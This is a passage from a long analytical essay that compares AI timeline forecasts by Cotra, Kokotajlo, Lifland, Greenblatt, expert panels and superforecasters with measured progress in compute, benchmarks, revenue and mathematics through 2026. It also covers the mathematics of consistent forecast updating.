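Cotra didn't say how many years each reason contributed, but her formula gives rough estimates for two of them. The new language-model anchor has a horizon of about one subjective second, compared with an average of 32 for her short-horizon anchor. Training compute is proportional to the horizon, so the requirement is 1.5 orders of magnitude lower, or a little under four years of growth at 2.5× a year. The effect on the combined median is smaller because this anchor has only part of the weight. The correction to the price of computation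 accounts for about two and a half years. Her three most important reasons all changed what developers would have to train, so somebody who tracked only budgets and chip prices would have missed most of the revision.

How a finding about training data changes a forecast depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. DeepMind's Chinchilla results suggested that training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, not as the 0.8 power that Cotra had assumed. Because her method bases the model's size on the brain, she treated the result as a reason for a later date. A commenter objected that discovering a more efficient way to train models can't put AI further away. The same discovery does make the date earlier for a forecaster who fixes the level of performance instead of the model's size.

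### Her predictions for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast AI progress through the end of the year. The longest time horizon METR had measured, at 50% success, was just under five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised this to a median of 24 hours in case the trend had recently steepened, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

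Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called these figures much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Because that estimate was imprecise, she also looked at the individual tasks. The test set contained 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Her new guess for December was over 100 hours.

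Her median for the time horizon had more than quadrupled, but she still gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Other forecasters had told her in the meantime that 10% seemed a bit high, but she returned to it after seeing the new evidence. Full automation also requires research judgement and creativity, and she thought AI systems were still worse than people at both.

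Cotra had sometimes erred in the other direction. For 2025, she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in a forecasting survey, though her forecast of AI revenue, about $17 billion, was far below the $30.5 billion that the organisers recorded. By spring 2026, according to Redwood Research, her median for "AI research parity" was early 2030. A field reaches parity when losing all its human workers would hurt it less than going back to the AI of 2020. Her median for parity in production, which covers much more of the economy, was mid-2032. Neither milestone is quite the transformative AI that she had forecast for 2040, but production parity is demanding enough to suggest that her forecast had moved several years earlier.

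### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on policy at OpenAI until mid-2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Since 2022, his median forecast for AGI had been 2027. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who extrapolated benchmark scores and then estimated the remaining gaps between benchmarks and real work. In August 2025, he moved it to the end of 2029.

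Several newspapers later wrote about these delays. The AI Futures Project said in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained substantial errors. By the group's next update, in April 2026, both forecasters had moved their dates earlier.

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | AGI: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030 |
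| August 2025 | AGI: end of 2029 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: late 2029 | Automated Coder: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 | Automated Coder: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: about the end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 |

The Automated Coder is the only milestone that Kokotajlo and Lifland both dated in December and again in April, and each moved his date about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed this mostly to changed inputs. Both forecasters now assumed that time horizons double every 4.5 months instead of every 5.5, and Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he required for the milestone. The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting even earlier dates, since there would have been good reason to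 doubt that automation would come so soon if nobody at those companies had expected it.

The November revision had a different cause. Lifland and colleagues now believed that AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7×, so they mainly revised their estimate of the feedback's strength. Lifland's forecast changed the most. In April, he had expected an Automated Coder in mid-2030, but in November he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, normally a later milestone, at least two and a half years before that.

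#### Where their difference came from

In April, a reader asked why the two forecasters' dates were two years apart. Lifland answered on the AI Futures Project blog by changing Kokotajlo's settings one at a time.

| Settings | Automated Coder | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | June 2028 | – |
| Doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 | 4 months |
| Also a required horizon of 125 years instead of 1 | December 2029 | 14 months |
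| Lifland's | November 2029 | –1 month |

The required horizon accounts for more than half of the two-year gap. Going from 1 year to 125 years takes seven doublings, or 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. The required horizon adds only 14 months because later doublings are faster in the model. Lifland thought the disagreement came partly from how to count the length of a project that many people work on in parallel.

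The other six months or so are the difference between the date Lifland's settings produce and his all-things-considered median of mid-2030. He called the largest remaining disagreement "vibes-level". Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents would lead to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer.

#### How they adjust the model's output

In August 2026, Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier after comparing it with the pace of events in *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. Kokotajlo calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at a 60% pace. He also became slightly more confident because the different methods roughly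 agreed.

Lifland moves the date later because he expects the model to have limitations that nobody has noticed, and he thinks a shortage of good training data could slow progress more than the model assumes. He expects the period after the Automated Coder to go faster than the model predicts, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. For the same reason, Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, caps the length of that period in most of his simulations. In a quarter of them he also sets a minimum of six months, in case real research has bottlenecks that the model lacks.

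Lifland's record with such adjustments is mixed. The model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond the Automated Coder, but his own median was 2030. In the August post on the AI Futures Project blog, he was glad of the difference because 2030 looked more accurate. By November, he expected AI to be doing the whole research job in 2027, and the old model's date looked better than his adjusted one. Lifland and Halstead both treat unknown problems as a reason for a later date. That makes sense for unforeseen obstacles, but a model's date can also be too late because of factors nobody has thought of.

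A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* was struck that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were not converging, even though Kokotajlo's median date for AI that is better than top experts at nearly everything was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Because they work together and see the same data, a lasting difference suggests that each gives the other's judgement fairly little weight. METR's report did more to bring their dates together than months of discussion had.

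### Greenblatt's forecasts from trends

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research extrapolates time horizons, judges how much work would remain at the end of the trend, and gives a probability without running a full model. His milestone is AI that can automate all AI research and development.

| Time of forecast | By the start of 2029 | By the start of 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 50% |
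| August 2025 | 15% | 45% |
| Spring 2026 | About 26% | – |

At the beginning of 2025, Greenblatt thought very fast progress that year was quite plausible, perhaps with horizons reaching eight hours by the summer. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains why he then lowered his probabilities. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically, but OpenAI's o3 model might have caused a single jump. He expected them to double every 170 days from then on. At that pace, AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in about four years, or mid-2029.

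To automate everything by the start of 2029, AI would have to handle month-long tasks much sooner. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that it would do so by the start of 2028, which would require the length of tasks it can complete to double every 96 days. Even then, he expected AI to need more than a year to go from benchmark tasks to automating all research engineering, and several more months before it could also choose research directions. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he put the chance of Anthropic's prediction coming true at about 6%.

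Early in 2026, several models in a row exceeded his expectations. He had expected horizons on software tasks with easily checked results to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, not 20 times. He also came to expect larger training runs that year and more help from AI with research. These revisions affect the growth rate and the feedback. He still thought AI had poor research taste and was improving at it much more slowly than at coding, so he made a smaller revision to the step from coding to full automation.

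Greenblatt's first revision multiplied the odds by 0.53 and his second multiplied them by 2.0, so the two almost cancel. He warned that his numbers were not very stable. In a comment on the April update from Kokotajlo and colleagues, he first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then checked his figures and found he was close to Lifland on both milestones.

Greenblatt also pointed out that readers can't subtract one median from another to find the time between two milestones. His medians for AI research parity and for AI that outperforms top experts were about 3.5 years apart, but he estimated that the gap would be about 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035. One reason for the difference is that each step has a small chance of taking very long, and these chances combine to push the later median back. He also expects the second step to be quicker if the first comes early.

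### What consistent updating requires

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after the next piece of news:

probability now = Σ (chance of each possible piece of news) × (probability after that news)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance and is waiting for a test result. They think there is a 40% chance of good news, which would raise their forecast to 35%, and a 60% chance of bad news, which would lower it to 10%. The weighted average of these is 20%, which matches their current forecast, as it should. If they expected their forecast to average 30% after the test, it should already be 30%.

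A very large revision can satisfy this rule. Suppose a forecaster saw a 25% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and would move to 60% after seeing an acceleration they considered only 4% likely. Without the acceleration, they would move to about 23.5%, so the probability-weighted average would still be 25%. The size of the AI Futures forecasters' jump in November is therefore no sign of inconsistency, but a reader could still question whether they should have considered the acceleration so unlikely.

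The rule also implies that forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own revisions on average. If a forecaster's revisions were all of similar size and equally likely to go up or down, five in a row would all go up one time in 32. A long run in one direction suggests that the forecaster updated too little each time. In 2022, Cotra suspected that she had done this. She had an incentive to move slowly, because a bigger change would make her earlier view look less reasonable, but most of her friends expected AI soon, which put pressure on her in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that his March 2025 article had been right about what would drive progress, but that its numbers for the trend were too low.

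Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt fit this pattern less well. All three moved to later dates during 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026, which might mean that they reacted too strongly to the latest models. Their reversals count for little more than one observation, because the three follow the same measurements and talk to each other. Kokotajlo's move in August 2025, for example, came just after a conversation with Greenblatt. Each has made only a handful of revisions, too few to show whether they over-reacted or the evidence really did favour later dates and then earlier ones.

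#### Why a median can keep slipping

The averaging rule applies to the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date. It doesn't apply to a median, which can move later every year without any mistake. If the chance of AGI is a constant 5% a year, the median wait is:

ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.95 = 13.5 years

After a year without AGI, the median wait is still 13.5 years, so the median date has moved one year later. But the probability of AGI within the original 14 years stays at 51.2% on average. After one year there is a 5% chance that AGI has arrived, and otherwise the probability for the remaining 13 years is 48.7%. The average is 0.05 + 0.95 × 48.7%, or 51.2%.

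A forecaster who gives AI a constant 2.3% chance of arriving each year will always have a median date 30 years away, as in Platt's law. A receding date is therefore not proof of error by itself, but it is suspicious when the forecaster also says that progress is bringing AI closer.

If a forecast puts the highest yearly chance of transformative AI in the near future, each year without it can move the median more than a year later. Cotra's 2022 forecast gave 10% by 2026, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. If she had learned only that transformative AI hadn't arrived by the end of 2026, her median would have moved to about 2045. Her dates moved earlier instead, so the progress she saw must have outweighed the four years without transformative AI.

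Cotra's forecast also gave 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036, which put less probability on each year from 2027 to 2030 than on the years before or after. Commenters found this odd, and she agreed that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high. She defended the steep drop after 2040 by arguing that spending can't keep rising so fast for decades, though she hadn't worked out exactly how the slowdown would affect each year.

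A forecaster's uncertainty can also grow. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the forecast for an Automated Coder, a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog said that it should on average, but that news pointing to a later date might widen the forecast. Compute and staff grow more slowly further into the future, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is needed covers more years.

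### Whether respectability shaped the first date

A forecaster can update perfectly from a badly chosen starting point, and Yudkowsky thought Cotra had chosen hers badly. In his 2021 critique, he suggested that people had settled on "30 years" for psychological reasons before anybody did a calculation, and that the biological anchors had enough loosely constrained parameters to produce that number. A date that far away lets people take AI seriously without committing to anything that sounds outlandish.

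One such parameter was the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra set at about half the speed measured in image recognition, where the compute needed had halved every 16 months. She argued that researchers had been optimising directly for that benchmark, while nobody could yet do the same for the cost of a transformative model, which might also need progress on several separate problems. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" about how far to adjust the figure and expected many readers to choose differently.

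This adjustment has a modest effect. With Cotra's other trends and a 1,000-fold limit on algorithmic gains, using the measured 16 months closes a gap of six orders of magnitude in about 12 years instead of 15. A gap of ten takes roughly 25 years either way, because the faster progress reaches the limit sooner. Without the limit, the faster progress would close that gap in about 20 years. The limit was also a judgement, so Yudkowsky's suspicion can apply to it too.

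Karnofsky replied that people who used the method reached medians as different as 15 and 40 years away. This rebuts the claim that the method pushes everyone towards 30 years, but not the milder criticism that each user can obtain a date they already find reasonable. If they could, we would expect their medians to vary this widely.

In 2016, Karnofsky claimed that there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Cotra reported her model's probability for 2036 specifically to check this claim, and it was 15%. People who trust the method will see this as support for Karnofsky's claim, but sceptics will note that Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky was one of its leaders.

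By 2022, it was clear that Cotra had overestimated the price of computation almost tenfold, which pushed her date later. Judged by her own method, she had also underestimated the data requirement, which pushed it earlier. The first error could reflect caution about an outlandish conclusion, but it could also be an ordinary mistake about chip prices.

Which date seems respectable also depends on the audience. Cotra saw value in showing outsiders that AI could come soon and that believing so wasn't crazy, which would favour a moderate date. But the people around her respected early dates. She had heard constant criticism that her timelines were too long and almost none that they were too short, though she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would have called them too short. Her public move to a median of 2040, only 18 years away, is some evidence against Yudkowsky's charge,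 but it also brought her closer to her friends' views.

One commenter on the 2022 update proposed building the model using only what people knew in 2018 and checking whether it predicts 2020, a test that doesn't depend on anybody's motives. This is difficult because the anchors give a date for one distant milestone and provide little information about what AI will be able to do before then. Cotra compared the problem to asking how good a mouse would be at coding if people had bred mice for it over thousands of years.

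## How the forecasts compare with events so far

It is too early to know who correctly predicted when transformative AI will arrive. But we can now check the inputs that Cotra and Davidson used, and we know the outcomes of many short-range forecasts about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics.

### The inputs of the compute models

The table compares Cotra's inputs, and those of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, with later measurements. Growth rates are per year.

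| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | At least $400 million |
| Growth of that cost | 1.3× to 1.4× | 1.1× | 3.5× |
| Improvement in FLOP per dollar | 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2× to 1.4× | 1.5× | About 3× |

The forecast growth rates for cost and FLOP per dollar are averages over decades, while the measurements cover only a few years, so the conclusions for those two rows could still change.

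Astral Codex Ten considers Cotra and Davidson close on both spending and chip prices, which is fair for the size of the budget. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost $400 million, or 40% of what Cotra expected the largest training run to cost that year. The superforecasters' median for 2050 was about $300 million, so GPT-4.5 passed it 25 years early. Both forecasts have so far been far too low on the growth of spending.

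Cotra's clearest error was in algorithmic progress, the input she had researched least. She took one study's rate of 1.7× a year for matching AlexNet and lowered it to about 1.3×. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the gap between 1.3× and the measured 3×, and the study's own rate accounts for the rest. Later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between hard tasks and easy ones, such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made most of the possible gains. The error may be even larger, since 3× is at the low end of current estimates.

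#### Two accounts of the growth rate

Astral Codex Ten's retrospective draws on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, but the retrospective and the update give different figures for the yearly growth of effective compute.

| | Expected by the original models | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | 3.6× | 10.7× |
| Crox | 2.5× | 12× |

The measured figures differ only in physical compute, for which Astral Codex Ten uses 3.6× and Crox about 4×. Both multiply this by 3× for algorithms. The difference hardly matters, since a gap of ten orders of magnitude takes 9.7 years to close at Astral Codex Ten's combined rate and 9.3 at Crox's.

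The difference between the expected figures matters more. In Davidson's original settings, the world economy grows 3% a year, the share spent on chips grows 19%, and the share of chips used in the largest training run grows 55%. Together these give 1.9× a year. Better software multiplies this by about 1.25, and slowly improving chips bring the total to about 2.5×. Cotra's trends from 2025 onwards also multiply to about 2.5×. The figure of 3.6× is probably a slip, because it matches Astral Codex Ten's figure for the measured growth of physical compute. It might instead include the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to rise unusually fast.

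Starting from 2.5× changes which input gets the blame. The next table corrects one part at a time, using Astral Codex Ten's measured rates.

| Growth rates | Total per year | Time to close ten orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5× | 25 years |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7× | 15 years |
| Algorithms corrected | 5.8× | 13 years |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 10 years |

Astral Codex Ten argues that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. That is roughly right, but correcting the estimate of physical compute alone would have moved the forecast nearly as far. Some of the extra growth in physical compute came from longer training runs, which neither model included.

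The same retrospective also assesses the model's early critics. Nostalgebraist's main target, Moore's law, turned out not to matter much, but he had also said in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress was weak. Yudkowsky had expected AI before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would find a better method first. No new method has replaced deep learning so far, but deep learning has advanced fast enough to make Cotra's date look late. Cotra's model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those in today's typical forecasts. Its range was too narrow because, as Hobbhahn had pointed out, it used fixed numbers for the growth rates.

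### Davidson's model with newer inputs

Crox changed the growth rates and the training requirement in Davidson's model. He started from a central run in which the economy is fully automated in 2040, slightly earlier than the median of Davidson's simulations.

| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original central run | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
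| Both changes | Late 2028 |

He then built three scenarios outside the model. The central one, with growth slowing over time, reached full automation in 2027 or 2028. The aggressive scenario reached it in 2026 and the conservative one in 2035, and his overall average was about 2030. Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers, but the growth rates account for only half of the change, bringing the model to late 2034. The other half comes from a new estimate of how much compute full automation needs.

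To get that estimate, Crox guessed that the best AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and put its effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from 2.5% leaves 5.3 orders of magnitude, which gives a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of Davidson's 10^36. Crox said the 2.5% was hard to ground in data and also tried 1% and 10%. With 1%, the requirement would be 10^33 FLOP, which adds about eight months at 12× growth. The assumed gap of six orders of magnitude matters more. If it were eight, the date would be nearly two years later, even without any slowdown in growth.

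An accurate forecast of spending, chips and algorithms doesn't show that a model has the right training requirement. A rough calculation shows that events haven't yet tested most of Cotra's distribution. Her requirements assume the algorithms of 2020. Adjusted for algorithmic progress since then, Crox's 10^27 FLOP for late 2024 becomes about 10^28, and two more years of growth at 10.7× a year bring it to about 10^30. That is 100 times the median of the lifetime anchor, so the absence of transformative AI counts against that anchor, but it had only 5% of the weight. At this rate, the short-horizon median of 10^31 is about a year away, and the medium-horizon median is more than four years away.

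Crox's scenarios also had the revenue of leading AI companies growing by 3× to 10× during 2025, and it grew 4.8×. The aggressive scenario had AI automating all tasks by the end of 2026, which was much too fast.

### Experts and superforecasters on AI questions

By late 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of these were about AI's test scores. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result AI achieved.

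| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results are independent. If they are, we can multiply the probabilities, which gives the whole set of results a chance of 1 in 500 according to the experts and 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters, a ratio of about 65 to 1. But better language models raised all four scores, so a forecaster who underestimated those models would have been wrong four times for one reason. If the four results amount to a single surprise, comparing the average probabilities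 is fairer. These are 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, a ratio of only 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is probably much closer to this second one.

The experts may also have done better on AI because specialists expect a lot from their own technology. On climate questions in the same tournament, that tendency made them less accurate. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did.

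Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median didn't clearly beat the rule either. This is mildly encouraging for compute models, which also extend trends. However, many of the questions were about things that change slowly or about unlikely events that didn't happen, and a simple rule does well on those.

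#### More recent forecasts

Later panels' forecasts were also mostly too low, as Todd found when he compared them with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Todd was a LEAP panelist, and his own forecasts were mostly too low as well.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | LEAP experts: 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
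| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

The most striking miss was on the programming benchmark. The median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

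The time-horizon question is a cleaner test because the panelists knew the starting point. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours, and the median was 2028 for superforecasters and 2030 for experts. If the horizon at 80% success doubled every 131 days, which is METR's recent estimate for the horizon at 50%, it would go from 3.1 hours to eight in about six months, so even the superforecasters must have expected progress to slow considerably.

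Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected benchmark scores in a straight line. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives 10% two years after the first score, whereas doubling every six months gives 32%. Todd's forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes.

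Forecasters who expected AI to arrive soon did much better on benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 421 people forecast year-end results in the 2025 open survey whose median date for human-level AI was 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real programming problems. Even this group underestimated revenue, forecasting $16 billion for three leading companies when the total was $30.4 billion.

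Within the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark scores no more accurately than people who expected it later, so the respondents' good forecasts are little reason to put more trust in their early dates. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still give a late date if they think the benchmarks leave out much of what real work requires. High scores can't settle whether they are right about that. Scores on the five benchmarks also tend to rise together, so five good forecasts are weaker evidence of skill than they would be if the scores were unrelated.

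### The Millennium Prize Problems

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI's AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

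The researchers' median forecast was 2054, about 29 years away, but the first solution took less than two years. A median still leaves some chance of an earlier solution. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, this median would imply about a 4% chance of one by September 2026.

Other forecasters gave earlier dates, but these were still much too late. LEAP's panelists estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Even on this easier condition, Murphy and colleagues reported a forecast of only 60% by 2040. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. The median among 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. That question requires publication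 in a peer-reviewed journal, so the forecast dates include time for peer review.

Todd had expected a wider gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many people who give late dates for AGI hold a similar view about research in general, and the results in mathematics count against it. The results are weaker evidence against the view that other kinds of work will take longer, because a proof is unusually easy to check and needs no experiments. They also don't count in favour of the compute models, which forecast when AI will be able to transform the economy, because neither Cotra nor Davidson derived a date for mathematics from theirs.

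### Company leaders and forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts were too optimistic, especially those by the heads of AI companies. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and found that only one, a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had come true. The other four were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete
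- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The site is unsigned and deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right. Hit-or-miss scoring also treats a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that is decades off. For example, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Amodei's prediction was too early for Anthropic and further off for other companies.

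Todd is less critical of company leaders. He found that events they predicted within six months usually happened in six to 18, so they underestimated the wait by up to a factor of three. The AI researchers overestimated the wait for a Millennium-type problem by a factor of about 17. LEAP's panel predicted much slower progress than company leaders did, so readers who used the panel's medians instead of the leaders' claims to allow for hype would often have overcorrected.

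Forecasts of the public reaction were also too high. The respondents in Epoch AI's review expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for leading AI companies at the end of 2026 also looked too high in October, although it was within his range.

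### How AI 2027 has done

The scenario *AI 2027* can be graded in more detail than most forecasts because it gave numbers for each stage. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which the scenario's writers published in August 2026, 16 months after the scenario, estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. A pace of 75% would mean that the world had reached the point the scenario predicted for 12 months after publication, four months behind schedule.

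The grade depends on how one combines the predictions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% when they averaged over categories, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they counted each prediction separately. They preferred the category average because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute and they didn't want one topic to dominate. By August they had dropped some older predictions, so the improvement since February may partly reflect the different set of questions.

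The scenario correctly predicted that coding would be the first part of AI research to become heavily automated. It put Chinese developers about six months behind the leading American company, and the gap was about four months in a comparison on Epoch AI's capabilities index. It wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and that the leading company would have secured itself against insiders and criminal hackers. It also underestimated revenue, forecasting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

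When the scenario was graded in August, its weakest quantitative predictions were about public attention to AI and how much AI speeds up research. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues judged that the speed-up METR had estimated at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. Better evidence explains part of this reversal, since the August grade relied on the forecasters' own estimates of the speed-up, which they had revised downwards since publication. Because the speed-up is so hard to measure, its grade can change a lot even if the speed-up itself changes little.

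Kokotajlo and colleagues built the scenario around their most likely year, which was earlier than their median estimates, so even 75% of the scenario's pace is a good result.

### Output and jobs

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Crox's central scenario included mass layoffs in some industries by the end of 2026.

This success is weak evidence of who will be right in the long run. Suppose we thought two forecasters were equally likely to be right. One expects AI to transform the economy by 2035 and had given a 90% chance that the economy would look normal in 2026. The other expects the transformation after 2070 and had given a 98% chance. A normal 2026 should lower our confidence in the first forecaster only from 50% to 48%.

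In an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, one LEAP superforecaster compared AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, to explain why self-driving cars would spread slowly, city by city and regulation by regulation, even as the technology improved. On that view, we should expect high benchmark scores alongside an ordinary economy. Revenue is the main evidence that people are putting AI to use faster than forecasters expected, but $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.1% of world output. If it tripled every year, it would take about two more years to reach 1%.

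The 2022 tournament gives a more direct reason for caution. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their views on long-term risks from AI or other sources. The next group of questions comes due in 2030, including the one about Bostrom and AGI, to which experts gave a 9% probability and superforecasters 1%.

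## Disagreements that remain and ways to combine forecasts

People can agree about how fast spending, chips and algorithms are improving and still give dates decades apart. In *AI Timelines* (November 2023), Habryka asked three forecasters when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Ege Erdil's was 40. All three had spent hundreds of hours on the question, and they debated it in writing for three hours.

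### Where the three forecasters placed the disagreement

Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from Cotra's model and Davidson's extension of it, but Kokotajlo's estimate of the training requirement was a few orders of magnitude lower. He gave less weight to the comparison with the human brain, and he thought nearly all of the training could use short tasks. He suggested, for example, 100 trillion data points of predicting the next moment, plus at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. If a moment is about a second, the short tasks total 10^14 subjective seconds and the long ones total at most the same, so the long tasks would at most double the training compute in Cotra's formula. Her medium-horizon anchor, by comparison, needs about 3,000 times as much compute as her short-horizon one.

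By 2023 Cotra mostly accepted both of his points. She still expected AI to need more scale and more tinkering than he did, because language models were bad at learning new things from a few examples and behaved erratically on unusual inputs. Cotra expected the first AI engineers to be excellent at coding, because developers had trained them for it, and much worse at picking up anything else. She compared them to grizzly bears, which are born with an instinct for catching salmon, rather than to humans, whose brains evolved for life on the savannah but can learn to run companies. She thought such systems could still speed up AI research a great deal, after many small delays.

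A modest disagreement about the training requirement can shift the median forecast a lot if rapid scaling ends between the two estimates. In 2023, companies could still raise their training budgets quickly by buying chips that already existed. Once a training run cost tens of billions of dollars, raising budgets further would mean building more chip factories. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI could do the remote jobs by that point, three or four years away, and Kokotajlo gave about 50%. Suppose effective compute grows 10× a year before then and 3× a year afterwards. An extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds one year in the first period and about two in the second.

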